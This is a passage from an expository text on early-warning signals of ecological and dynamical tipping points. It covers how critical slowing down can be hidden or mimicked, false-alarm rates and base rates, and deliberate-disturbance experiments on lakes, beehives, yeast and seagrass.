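Even when change is slow, the date of a transition is hard to forecast because the forecast depends on how the trend is extended. Suppose that m in the fold equation falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 years. The recovery rate, 2√m, is 2 at the start and 1 after 75 years, and a straight line through those values reaches zero in year 150, 50 years too late. The square of the rate falls in a straight line, so extending it gives the right date. Near a Hopf bifurcation, however, the rate itself falls in a straight line,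 so the analyst has to know which bifurcation is coming. Both methods give the wrong date if the forcing reverses.

### Slowing that the measurements hide

A system with many variables may be losing stability in only one direction. Suppose that X is the slowing variable, Y is a stable one that fluctuates independently, and the instrument records a mixture of the two. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write the mixture as

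Z = cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

so that

Var(Z) = cos²θ · Var(X) + sin²θ · Var(Y)

The autocorrelation of Z is an average of those of X and Y, weighted by how much each contributes to the variance. Unless θ is exactly 90 degrees, the variance of Z still grows without limit in theory and its autocorrelation still approaches 1, but both may rise too late to be useful. In the fold equation, the variance of X grows tenfold as m falls from 1 to 0.01. If Y contributes twenty times as much variance as X does at m = 1, the total rises only from 21 to 30. An alarm set at a 50 per cent increase would sound at m = 0.44 for X alone but only at about m = 0.008 for the mixture, by which time a shock may well have carried the system over the hilltop.

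Inertia can also hide the signal. The model that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use can be pictured as a heavy object on a weakening spring, with friction η, spring strength k and random noise of strength s. The variance of the object's position is s²/(2ηk), which grows without limit as k falls to zero. The variance of its velocity is s²/(2η), which doesn't depend on k, so a record of velocity would show no rise in variance as the spring weakened. When friction is strong, the object returns to equilibrium so slowly from the start that the autocorrelation of its position is already close to 1 and has little room to rise.

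An analyst with data on every variable can still monitor the wrong one. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, simulated ocean plankton in which slowly changing turbulence pushes a population of prey towards a fold. Analysts often start with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of variables that fluctuates most, on the assumption that this is the least stable part of the system. Here it would have picked out the predators, which always recover slowly, although turbulence hardly affects their recovery. The prey were losing stability but still recovered faster than the predators.

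The prey's autocorrelation rose as expected, but their variance fell. In this model the shocks are proportional to the number of prey, which was declining, so the noise weakened as the transition approached. The same thing happened in a plain fold equation when Morr and colleagues cut the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06. That cut alone reduces the variance to 9 per cent of its former value, and the recovery rate would have to fall to less than a tenth of its own former value to offset this.

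These results count against a rule Ditlevsen and Johnsen defended, that only a joint rise in variance and autocorrelation is a valid warning. They argued that autocorrelation could rise alone only if the noise weakened in step with the recovery rate, which would be a strange coincidence. In the plankton model, the shrinking population weakens the noise as recovery slows, so anyone who followed the rule would have missed the collapse.

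### Rising indicators without a threshold

Stronger shocks raise only the variance, but noise with a memory, known as red or coloured noise, can raise both indicators in a perfectly stable system. Suppose that each disturbance fades at a rate b rather than vanishing at once, while the system recovers at a rate a. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen derive

V = s²/(2ab(a + b))

ρ = (a·exp(−bΔ) − b·exp(−aΔ))/(a − b)

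Swapping a and b leaves both formulas unchanged. If both rates start at 2, lowering either one to 0.2 multiplies the variance by about 18, and the autocorrelation changes by the same amount whichever rate falls. If the weather over a lake becomes more persistent, the lake can therefore show the standard warning signals without having lost any resilience.

A system can also slow down and then change smoothly. Kefi and colleagues, cited by Boettiger and Hastings, found that the indicators can rise before such changes. The lake equation shows why. Its recovery rate is b − r·f′(x), with b now the rate at which nutrients leave the water. If b = h = 1 and p = 8, as before, but recycling is weakened from r = 1 to r = 0.45, the lake has only one stable state at any nutrient load. As the load rises, the recovery rate still falls from nearly 1 to about 0.09 before it climbs again. The variance would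 rise more than tenfold, and turbidity would rise steeply with the load, but without a jump or hysteresis.

A less familiar cause is the way in which variables push one another. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, reduce it to two variables, n and r:

dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise

dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

When κ is large, n strongly affects r, but r has little effect on n. With α = 1.5 and κ = 10, a deviation of 1 in n produces a deviation of about 2.7 in r before both die away. The system is still stable, because its eigenvalues, which give the long-run rates of growth or decay, are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for any value of κ. A bifurcation would require one of them to reach zero. Such a system is called non-normal, and κ measures how far it departs from the normal case, κ = 1, in which the two variables affect each other equally.

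Solving the equations for α = 1.5, a value that *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) also uses in its analysis of the model, gives the following indicators for r at a sampling interval of 0.5:

| κ | Slowest recovery rate | Variance, relative to κ = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 23 | 0.89 |

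An analyst watching r while κ grows would see both indicators rise and would probably conclude that a transition was near. Troude and colleagues simulated this case alongside real approaches to several kinds of bifurcation, and the trends looked much alike. They also argue that strong non-normality produces temporary warning signals even when κ is constant. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon team, 2026) reports a result that limits this claim. In ten-variable systems, a standard trend detector raised false alarms in about 3 per cent of cases when non-normality was strong but constant, and in 94 to 100 per cent when it was growing. An AI research platform ran the study under a human investigator. The study did not reproduce the mechanism in a nonlinear model of interacting species, so it is unclear how often growing non-normality causes false alarms outside linear models.

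A real transition can still follow such an alarm. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) extends the argument to nonlinear systems, where amplified fluctuations can push a system out of its basin of attraction even though no eigenvalue has approached zero.

### Telling the cases apart

Changing noise is the easiest of these causes to check for, given enough data. Morr and colleagues estimate the restoring force and the noise separately. For each value of the state, they average the change to the next measurement to get the force, and the squared change to get the strength of the noise. The slope of the force near the stable state is the recovery rate. In the plankton model, this showed that the prey were recovering more slowly while their noise was weakening. But the method needs closely spaced measurements. The ordinary indicators detected slowing more reliably on short or coarse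 records of a single variable.

Treating rising autocorrelation as a warning also assumes white noise, meaning disturbances that are uncorrelated over time. If the disturbances are correlated, an analyst can't tell from the system's record alone whether the system is recovering more slowly or the disturbances are fading more slowly, because swapping the two rates leaves the autocorrelation unchanged at every interval. The analyst also needs a separate record of the disturbances, such as weather data for a lake.

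Longer sampling intervals help distinguish non-normal amplification from a real bifurcation. Near a real bifurcation, the autocorrelation approaches 1 at any fixed interval. In the two-variable model, at an interval of 5, it rises only from 0.07 to 0.10 as κ goes from 1 to 10, because the slowest recovery rate doesn't change. Troude and colleagues report a correlation time that grows with κ², but they define it by the initial slope of the autocorrelation, which doesn't reflect the later, faster decay. They also found that movements in n precede the large swings in r, which provides a second test if both variables are recorded. Estimating the eigenvalues directly is riskier, since small errors in the estimated interactions can change them a lot when κ is large.

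None of these checks can distinguish a fold from a steep but smooth change. A lake with weak recycling really does recover slowly in the middle of its range, and even a perfect estimate of its recovery rate wouldn't show whether it has a second stable state. Finding out requires evidence other than the fluctuations, such as past hysteresis in the same lake or a tested model of its feedbacks.

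## How often the indicators raise false alarms and miss real transitions

For most real systems, nobody can rule out every cause of a rising indicator other than an approaching transition, so how far to trust an alarm depends on how often such alarms have been wrong. The missed-detection rate is the share of transitions that come without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a transition in which an alarm sounds.

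### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose three lakes collapsed after Kendall's τ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, while four similar lakes survived with values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. The analyst has to choose how high τ must be to count as an alarm.

| Alarm if τ exceeds | Collapses detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

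Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more collapses but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at zero for both, where the alarm never sounds, and ends at 100 per cent for both, where it always sounds. An indicator that does no better than chance follows the diagonal between these two points.

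The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing system scores higher than a randomly chosen survivor. The seven lakes form twelve pairs of one collapsing lake and one survivor, and the collapsing lake has the higher τ in nine of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect indicator has an AUC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that survivors tend to score higher.

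The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working alarm uses only one. For a single threshold, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend informedness, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect alarm and 0 for one that performs at chance. For the seven lakes, it is 0.42 at a threshold of 0.5.

### Why most alarms can be false

Now suppose that 5 per cent of lakes are heading for a transition, and that an alarm sounds in 70 per cent of those and in 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 lakes, 50 are heading for a transition, and the alarm sounds in 35 of them. It also sounds in 190 of the other 950. Only 35 of the 225 alarms are true, or about 16 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

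P(transition | alarm) = P(alarm | transition) · P(transition) / P(alarm) = 0.70 × 0.05 / 0.225 ≈ 0.16

This alarm still triples the estimated risk, from 5 to 16 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2 per cent. But for half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 4 per cent with no loss of detections.

If half of the lakes were heading for a transition, 78 per cent of the same alarms would be true. Many tests use equal numbers of systems with and without a transition, as Ritchie and colleagues did with their 100 collapsing and 100 surviving ocean simulations. This works well for measuring the two error rates but gives little indication of how many alarms will be true in practice. Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, warns that high AUC values can mislead for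 this reason when transitions are rare. Adding more surviving systems of the same kind lowers the share of true alarms but leaves the AUC unchanged, on average.

The base rate, 5 per cent in this example, is usually unknown for a real system. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest estimating it from model simulations, records of past climates or expert judgement.

### Why a warning needs a time horizon

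Whether an alarm counts as false depends on its horizon, the period the warning covers. If a lake turns turbid twelve years after an alarm, the alarm was correct under a twenty-year horizon but false under a ten-year one. A shorter horizon also lowers the base rate. A 5 per cent risk over ten years is about 0.5 per cent a year, so with the same error rates, fewer than 2 per cent of one-year alarms would be true.

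Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulated a system with a fold and scored warnings that a transition would occur within a stated time horizon. The control parameter rose past the fold in about half of the runs and stopped short of it in the others. At each date, they estimated the recovery rate, fitted a straight line to its recent squared values and extended the line to the end of the horizon. They counted an alarm if the line ended below a chosen threshold. For each combination of date and horizon, they compared 100 runs in which a transition followed within the horizon with 100 in which none did.

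The warnings were good when the transition was near and the horizon was short. They quickly got worse when made earlier or for longer horizons, even though the simulated system met the theory's assumptions. In a second set of runs, the control parameter rose and then fell back, peaking either just short of the fold or just past it. The AUC was substantially lower in these runs, and warnings made too early or for too long a horizon could be useless.

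The indicators can also give little advance warning because of what drives the system. Ashwin and colleagues considered a slow system whose collapse pushes a faster one over its threshold. The trend in the faster system can then give a reliable warning only once the slow one is already collapsing.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Analysts who collect records of known collapses and find rising variance in most of them have estimated the probability of an alarm given a transition. A lake manager needs the probability of a transition given an alarm. In the example above, the first probability is 70 per cent and the second is 16 per cent. Boettiger and Hastings saw the two being confused in research on early warnings, and compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to argue that a defendant is unlikely to be innocent because the evidence would be unlikely if they were.

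Records of collapses alone can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because they contain no cases in which a false alarm could occur. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes lake sediments in which Wang and others found flickering years before the water turned turbid, and calls this a robust warning of the collapse. But this lake was studied because it turned turbid, so its record can't show how often lakes flicker and stay clear.

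Lehnertz points out that an analyst who ignores false alarms can easily tune a method to detect every transition. One safeguard he describes is to compare the method with alarms that sound equally often but at random times. A random alarm that is on 20 per cent of the time will coincide with about 20 per cent of the transitions by chance. The comparison matters in epilepsy, Lehnertz's field, because falling asleep or waking up can change a brain recording in ways that cause some methods to give false warnings of a seizure.

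### Nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, avoided this selection by including lakes that hadn't changed. They took long plankton records from nine lakes in North America, Europe, Israel and Japan, and first tested which lakes had undergone a critical transition. They counted a transition only if the total amount of plant or animal plankton jumped both at some point in time and at some point along a combined measure of temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The values also had to form two clusters, and both states had to occur under some of the same conditions, as they would with hysteresis.

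Only four of the eighteen plankton communities qualified: the animal plankton of Lakes Kasumigaura and Monona, and the plant plankton of Lakes Kinneret and Washington. Several others had changed abruptly but failed the remaining tests. O'Brien and colleagues call the classification a best guess because observations alone can't establish the mechanism.

The study then divided the records by genus and cut them off before any transition. This left 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that didn't, each covering 9 to 30 years. The comparison included the usual moving window, an expanding window that keeps all earlier data and signals an alarm when the indicator moves too far from its past average, and versions of both that combine several genera. For each method, the study removed trends and seasonal patterns in whichever way worked best on the 44 series that led up to a transition, to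 give the method its best chance of success.

Even so, most methods were no better than chance. The expanding window that combined several genera did best, with an estimated 71 per cent probability of classifying a yearly series correctly (95 per cent interval 47 to 87). For the usual moving window on single genera, the probability was only 29 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because a method that never raised an alarm would have classified 242 of the 286 series correctly, or 85 per cent.

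The most consistent indicator was based on the mixture of genera whose fluctuations persisted longest. In yearly data, it detected 70 per cent of the transitions but also raised false alarms in 48 per cent of the other cases, giving an informedness of 0.22. In monthly data, the informedness was 0.11. If the base rate were 5 per cent, an alarm from the yearly version would raise the estimated risk only to about 7 per cent.

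These rates are uncertain in both directions. The 44 series come from only four communities, so they represent far fewer than 44 independent transitions, and the methods had been tuned on the same lakes. But O'Brien and colleagues also treated every genus as a possible sign of change in its whole community, though theory predicts that some species slow down much more than others. Someone who knew which species to watch might do better, but identifying them usually takes a calibrated model of the lake, which few managers have.

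According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier tests on aquatic ecosystems also found the indicators unreliable, but those tests used only moving windows on single variables. Proverbio and colleagues describe results in the field as mixed, citing among others an evaluation of natural aquatic ecosystems by Gsell and others (2016) and a test on the re-emergence of COVID-19 by Proverbio and others (2022).

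Infectious diseases should suit the theory fairly well. A disease can spread once each case causes more than one new case on average, and in standard models this threshold is a transcritical bifurcation. But in 2026 J. M. Drake and Rohani published *No evidence for critical slowing down before measles outbreaks in the US, 2006–2025*. Such a result need not count against the theory, because a traveller who brings measles into a community with few vaccinated people can start an outbreak without any recent change in that community's immunity. A health department would still count that outbreak as a missed detection.

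### Ten beehives

The honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues is much smaller than the lake study, but its two groups are unusually easy to compare. The five infested hives stood 4 kilometres from the five that the researchers treated against mites, so the groups had similar weather but most mites could not spread between them. A probe in the centre of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018, and the team estimated the number of bees about once a month. Four of the five infested colonies collapsed, while the fifth and all the treated colonies survived.

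Proverbio and colleagues removed the trend from each temperature record and computed the indicators using only the data available on each date. They measured the trend in each indicator with Kendall's τ and calculated how well τ separated the bee colonies that collapsed from those that survived.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
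| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | – | 0.48 |
| Spectral reddening | – | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.32 means that variance tended to rise more consistently in the colonies that survived than in those that failed. The daily minimum did no better than chance, although earlier research had proposed it as a promising sign of a failing colony.

With ten colonies, however, such differences can easily arise by chance. If each colony has one score and the indicator is useless, the standard deviation of the AUC is

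√((4 + 6 + 1)/(12 × 4 × 6)) ≈ 0.20

Every value in the table is within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the data can't show that the mean is better than variance, or that variance is worthless. Separating a true AUC of 0.66 from chance by two standard deviations would take about 27 colonies of each kind. Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the design. All but one of the infested colonies collapsed and none of the others did, so an indicator that only detected mites, or some difference between the two sites, would have looked like a predictor of collapse.

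The alarm results are more discouraging than the AUC. The mean was the best indicator, and Proverbio and colleagues chose the thresholds for it that best separated the colonies in these same data. They raised an alarm when τ stayed above the threshold for at least five days. With daily averages, the alarm sounded in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. With 20-minute data, it sounded in all ten. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an imperfect alert a month ahead could help a beekeeper, and some alarms did come weeks before the hive's temperature pattern changed in autumn. But the alarm also came about a month before that change in two of the healthy hives, so it would not help a beekeeper who already treats every hive in September.

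Several factors may explain the poor results. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, and in some hives the temperature stayed steady while the colony shrank. The temperature fluctuations already resembled red noise long before any collapse, so they could not redden much further. Variance and autocorrelation in the 20-minute data also jumped when someone handled the sensors.

Proverbio and colleagues simulated ten separate records at ten fixed death rates, from 0.25 to 0.35 a day, and computed the trend across them. A year of data gave no lasting signal. Each record had to be about 1,600 days long, so the trend required about 44 years of simulated data in total.

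Much of this is because the model colony recovers slowly. Solving the equations at a death rate of 0.25 gives a recovery rate of about 0.013 a day, or a relaxation time of about 75 days, so a one-year record contains only about five relaxation times. (The paper reports that the recovery rate falls from 0.078 to 0.056, but it has to be almost zero at the highest death rate, which is close to the bifurcation.) Measuring the temperature more often can't make up for a record that covers so few recoveries.

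### Can a false alarm be right about lost resilience?

Defenders of the indicators can reply that these tests should check whether the system lost resilience, which is what critical slowing down reflects, rather than whether a transition followed. A system that has lost resilience may still survive if conditions improve or no large shock arrives. An alarm in such a system correctly detects the loss of resilience, even though the predicted transition doesn't happen.

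An indicator can raise a false alarm even when it is measured correctly. In one simulation by Ashwin and colleagues, the control parameter rose towards the fold but turned back just short of it. The recovery rate fell and the estimate tracked it correctly, but extrapolating the trend predicted a transition that never happened.

Defending a false alarm as a correct sign of lost resilience requires evidence that resilience fell. Ashwin and colleagues could check this because they knew the equations of their simulated system. Without an independent measure of resilience, anyone can defend every false alarm this way, and no result could count against the indicator.

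The two field studies allow a rough test. If a transition follows a gradual loss of resilience, the systems that collapsed must have lost a great deal of it, so an indicator of that loss should score them higher, on average, than the survivors, even if some survivors weakened too. In the lakes, the most consistent indicator gave a warning in 70 per cent of the series with a transition and 48 per cent of those without, a weak difference in the right direction. In the hives, neither variance nor autocorrelation scored clearly higher in the colonies that died. Weakening among the survivors could therefore explain individual false alarms, but it can't explain an AUC near 0.5 unless the survivors had weakened about as much as the systems that collapsed.

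Proverbio and colleagues note that all bee colonies become more fragile towards winter, and for that reason they did not count alarms in surviving hives as correct. If every hive loses resilience in autumn, an alarm may be accurate and still not help a beekeeper decide which hive to treat. O'Brien and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from lake data. They recommend that managers monitor stability for its own sake, using measures that don't assume an approaching bifurcation, because an unexpected loss of stability is a concern whether or not a transition follows.

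### How costs set the threshold

Whether an alarm is good enough depends on what people will do about it. Let B be the loss that an action would prevent if a transition is coming, and C the cost of the action. Acting makes sense when the probability of a transition is greater than C/B. In the example with 1,000 lakes, that probability is 16 per cent after an alarm and 2 per cent without one. The alarm can therefore change the decision only if the action costs between 2 and 16 per cent of the loss it would prevent. If it costs less, the manager should act even without an alarm, and if it costs more, the manager shouldn't act even after one. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, in which the action costs nothing and so nobody needs a warning.

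For the most consistent indicator in the lake study, at the same base rate, the share of alarms that are correct shrinks to a range of about 3 to 7 per cent. If restoring a lake cost a tenth of the damage it prevented, a manager who acted on every alarm would do worse than one who never acted.

Costs also determine where to put the threshold. Lowering it slightly adds some detections and some false alarms. With a base rate q, the change pays off as long as

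(increase in detection rate) / (increase in false-alarm rate) > (1 − q)·C / (q·(B − C))

With a base rate q of 5 per cent and an action that costs a tenth of the loss, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least 2.1 points of extra detections. If the action costs only a fiftieth of the loss, 0.4 points are enough, and the best threshold is much lower. A common rule, which Ashwin and colleagues also use, chooses the threshold whose point on the ROC curve lies closest to perfect detection without false alarms. This rule is convenient for comparing methods, but it ignores costs and base rates.

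O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in a very sensitive alarm when a missed transition would do more harm than an unnecessary intervention. Their example is a trained classifier that caught 92 per cent of the transitions in monthly data but raised false alarms in 80 per cent of the cases without one. If 5 per cent of cases end in a transition, an alarm from this classifier raises the probability of one only to 5.7 per cent, so a manager worried about missing a transition might as well intervene everywhere.

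Timing also affects the costs. Du Plessis and colleagues subtract the time needed to make a decision and carry it out from the lead time. If nothing is left, even a correct alarm comes too late to prevent the transition, though it may leave time to prepare for the consequences, which is usually a different action with its own costs. False alarms can also make people less willing to act on the next alarm, and a successful intervention can make a true alarm look false. Because costs and delays differ between users, Du Plessis and colleagues expect a single indicator to need several thresholds and horizons.

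## Measuring resilience by deliberate disturbance

The lake and beehive studies inferred resilience from uncontrolled fluctuations. A more direct method, which ecologists call a pulse experiment, is to disturb the system on purpose and time its recovery. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, proposed slow recovery as a sign that a system is close to a catastrophic shift. They explained the slowing for both fold and transcritical bifurcations, so slow recovery doesn't indicate which of the two the system is approaching.

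### From a push to a recovery rate

After a small push of size e₀, the deviation from the stable state shrinks as

e(t) = e₀·exp(−at), so that ln e(t) = ln e₀ − at

The logarithm of the deviation plotted against time is a straight line with slope −a. Suppose someone filters some of the algae out of a pond, so chlorophyll drops 4 units below its usual level, and two days later it is still 2 units below. The recovery rate, a, is then (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. If the same disturbance is repeated a year later, after more phosphorus has entered the pond, and the deviation takes ten days to halve, the rate has fallen to about 0.07 a day. In practice, researchers take many measurements during each return and fit the exponential to all of them.

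The push has to stand out from the natural fluctuations, yet the formula holds only for small deviations. In the fold equation, let D = 2√m be the distance to the hilltop and d a push towards it. Then

dd/dt = −d·(D − d)

A tiny deviation shrinks at the rate D, but one that reaches halfway to the hilltop starts to shrink at half that rate, and one of the same size in the other direction starts at one and a half times that rate. Repeating the same push toward the hilltop as conditions worsen therefore exaggerates the slowing. With d = 0.1, the initial rate falls from 1.9 at m = 1 to 0.1 at m = 0.01, a factor of 19, while the true recovery rate, D, falls by a factor of 10. Fitting only the last part of each return avoids most of this error.

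### What a push gains

Researchers can distinguish slow recovery from slowly fading disturbances by pushing the system, but not from a passive record. If they time the pushes independently of natural disturbances, the average return after many pushes follows the system's own recovery rate, however persistent or variable those disturbances are. A single return still contains noise, so they have to push hard or push often.

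A push also saves time. Suppose that the disturbances are white noise, the resting level is known and the instrument records continuously. The relative error of the estimated recovery rate is then roughly

√(2/(aT)) for a passive record of length T

2/k for one push of k standard deviations of the natural fluctuations

A push of ten standard deviations gives an estimate of resilience with an error of about 20 per cent, the same as passive recording for 50 relaxation times. The simulated bee colony has a relaxation time of about 75 days, so passive recording would take about ten years. Nearly all the information from a single push would come within five months.

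The researcher must, however, push the part of the system that is losing stability. In the plankton model of Morr and colleagues, removing some predators would have shown a slow recovery that hardly depended on turbulence, even as the prey population approached its fold bifurcation. Researchers also cannot apply a measured push to many systems, such as the Atlantic overturning circulation.

### When the test causes the transition

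If a test pushes the system past the unstable state, it causes the shift it was meant to predict. *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* implies this in its account of noise-induced transitions.

The danger grows as the threshold approaches. In the fold equation with noise of strength 0.01, a push of ten standard deviations at m = 1 amounts to 0.05, a fortieth of the distance to the hilltop. At m = 0.01, the fluctuations are larger and the hilltop is much closer, so the same number of standard deviations covers about four fifths of the distance, and ordinary fluctuations could carry the system over the top. Cutting the push to three standard deviations would be safer but would raise the error to about 67 per cent. Pushing away from the hilltop is better if the researcher knows which direction that is. With either approach, each return takes ten times as long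 as at m = 1, and conditions may change before it is over.

### Cyanobacteria under rising light

Annelies Veraart and colleagues tried the method on a living population in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012). They grew cyanobacteria, which need light but suffer from too much. In a dense culture, the cells shade one another. As the culture thins, each cell gets more light, which thins the culture further.

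Veraart and colleagues disturbed a culture under increasing light and measured how fast it recovered. The light started at 477 micromoles of photons per square metre per second and rose by 23 each day, according to *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024). The record covers almost 29 days, so the light would have more than doubled by the end.

*Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that the population recovered more slowly as the light increased, and collapsed once the light passed a critical level. The passive indicators, autocorrelation and variance, rose towards the collapse, which is consistent with the slowing recovery. *Network resilience* (2020) describes how Veraart and colleagues compared these trends with 1,000 artificial datasets containing only uncorrelated, normally distributed measurement noise. The comparison makes measurement noise an unlikely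 explanation for the trends, but it is a weak test of other explanations, because successive measurements are somewhat correlated even in a perfectly stable culture. The measured recovery rates are better evidence because they don't depend on such a comparison.

The light was only ever increased, so the culture was always older when the light was stronger, and anything else that changed with age could also have slowed its recovery. Adaptation is one possible change. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* describes a separate experiment in which light-stressed cyanobacteria showed hysteresis between two stable states but also adapted during the experiment and avoided extinction. If the organisms adapt, the threshold can move while researchers are measuring the distance to it.

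### Yeast near collapse

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) avoided the problem of age by keeping many populations of baker's yeast under constant conditions, each at a different distance from the threshold. The yeast fed on sucrose, which the cells break down outside their walls, so each cell benefits from the sugar its neighbours release. The cells grow about 40 per cent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and a population that becomes too sparse can't replace the cells it loses.

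Dai and colleagues set each culture's losses by diluting it daily. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they moved one part in 750 into fresh medium and discarded the rest. They started cultures at many densities under each of eight dilution factors and watched which survived, to locate the stable density and the critical density below which a population dies out. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, the outcome depended on the starting density, and the stable and critical densities moved closer together as the factor rose. Above 1,600, every population collapsed. Hardly any other early-warning study has so directly measured the fold, the point where the stable and critical densities meet.

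They then followed the natural fluctuations of at least 46 replicate populations at each factor for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time, a measure of how long fluctuations remain correlated, rose from less than two days to more than a week. This is equivalent to a rise in lag-1 autocorrelation at daily intervals from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness showed no systematic change.

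Dai and colleagues also estimated the return time directly, by fitting an exponential to the populations' approach to their stable density. In theory the return time equals the autocorrelation time, and both increased clearly towards the fold. This supports using fluctuations instead of a deliberate push, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers kept the disturbances much the same at every dilution factor, and 46 replicate populations made up for a record of only five days. The two estimates could easily disagree for a manager with one lake and changing weather.

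### A steep valley can be narrow

Even a perfect measurement of the recovery rate says little about the largest push a system can survive. To see why, let the distance to the hilltop vary independently of the recovery rate:

de/dt = −a·e·(1 − e/w)

Here e is a deviation towards the hilltop, a is the recovery rate after a small push, and w is the width of the valley on that side. In the fold equation both a and w equal 2√m, so measuring one gives the other, but other systems have no such rule.

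Suppose one pond has a = 4 per day and w = 1, and another has a = 0.5 per day and w = 6. After a push of 0.1, the first pond recovers about eight times as fast, with a relaxation time of six hours rather than two days, so it appears more resilient. But a push of 2 sends the first pond into its other state, while the second returns to normal. Now suppose w in the second pond shrinks from 6 to 1 while a stays at 0.5. The pond loses five sixths of its ecological resilience, yet it still recovers from small pushes at almost the same speed.

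Near a fold, the recovery rate and the width of the basin of attraction must eventually shrink together. Further away, they can move in opposite directions, even as a result of a policy meant to help. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a policy could make a system more stable by one standard while shrinking the range of states from which it can recover, and that the usual indicators might then mislead.

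Dai and colleagues added 30 grams of salt per litre for one day to yeast populations at dilution factors from 250 to 825. Those at low factors recovered, while those at higher factors died out. Yet the fluctuations began to grow substantially only at a factor of about 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly only above 1,200. A one-day shock could therefore destroy a population whose passive indicators had barely changed. The salt shock was severe, but the indicators do not show whether a population would survive a shock of any particular size, which is a problem for a manager who expects one.

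### What larger pushes reveal

In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) used larger pushes to estimate the width as well. They measured how fast the population changed at each density during its return, rather than fitting one recovery rate to the whole return.

The fold equation shows why this helps. At a fixed state x, the rate of change is m − x², which falls linearly as m falls. At x = 0.5, for example, it is 0.75 when m = 1 and 0.55 when m = 0.8. A line through these two points reaches zero at m = 0.25, where 0.5 is the stable state. The same calculation at x = −0.5 locates the unstable state, and repeating it for many values of x traces both states up to the fold. The ordinary recovery rate, 2√m, instead follows a curve that is easy to extend wrongly.

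Ghadami and colleagues started yeast populations below their stable density at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, with seven replicates in each experiment. From the densities on the day before and the day after, they calculated the growth rate at each density:

λ = (ln r₊ − ln r₋)/2

They then extended the trend in λ to zero. For a dilution factor of 1,400, which they had not used in the forecast, they predicted a stable density of 57,500 cells per microlitre and a critical density of 24,800. By that estimate, the population could survive a sudden loss of up to about 57 per cent.

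Ghadami and colleagues forecast a fold at a factor of 1,582. A model fitted to separate experiments put it at about 1,505, and direct observation placed it between 1,400 and 1,600. The forecast was about 5 per cent higher than the model estimate, but the difference in the remaining safety margin is proportionally larger. At a factor of 1,300, the margin is 282 according to the forecast and 205 according to the model, so if the model is right, the forecast overstated the margin by more than a third. Ghadami and colleagues note that the model estimate is also uncertain, and that forecasts get less accurate the further they extend beyond the measured conditions.

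The method requires disturbances large enough to move the system through much of the range of states from which it can recover, and some may cause it to collapse. In a laboratory, a collapse means losing only a test tube of yeast.

### Clearing small plots in the field

Ecologists can limit the damage from a deliberate disturbance by confining it to a small part of an ecosystem. *Slower recovery forewarns tipping points in salt marsh ecosystems*, a 2017 statement from NIOZ, the Royal Netherlands Institute for Sea Research, describes slowing recovery in salt marshes as a sign that a tipping point is imminent. "Imminent" is too strong, because the slowing usually starts well before the tipping point.

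*Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* reports a similar test at Banc d'Arguin in Mauritania, where seagrass grows at the southern limit of its range. The researchers cleared patches of different sizes at different heights on the tidal flats, where conditions are harsher higher up. Recovery was slower higher up, and even large clearings low on the flats recovered faster than small ones in the high zone. Because the study compared different places rather than the same place over time, the slower recovery may reflect slower growth higher up rather than a nearby threshold.

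The larger clearing in the highest zone had still not recovered after three and a half years. The researchers inferred that they might have come close to tipping the system into another state. The clearing might also have been recovering very slowly, or it might have already tipped, and only longer observation could distinguish these possibilities.

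## Signals across space and networks

It can take years to time the recovery of a cleared plot or to record the natural fluctuations of a slow system. A researcher with many similar units can instead measure them all once.

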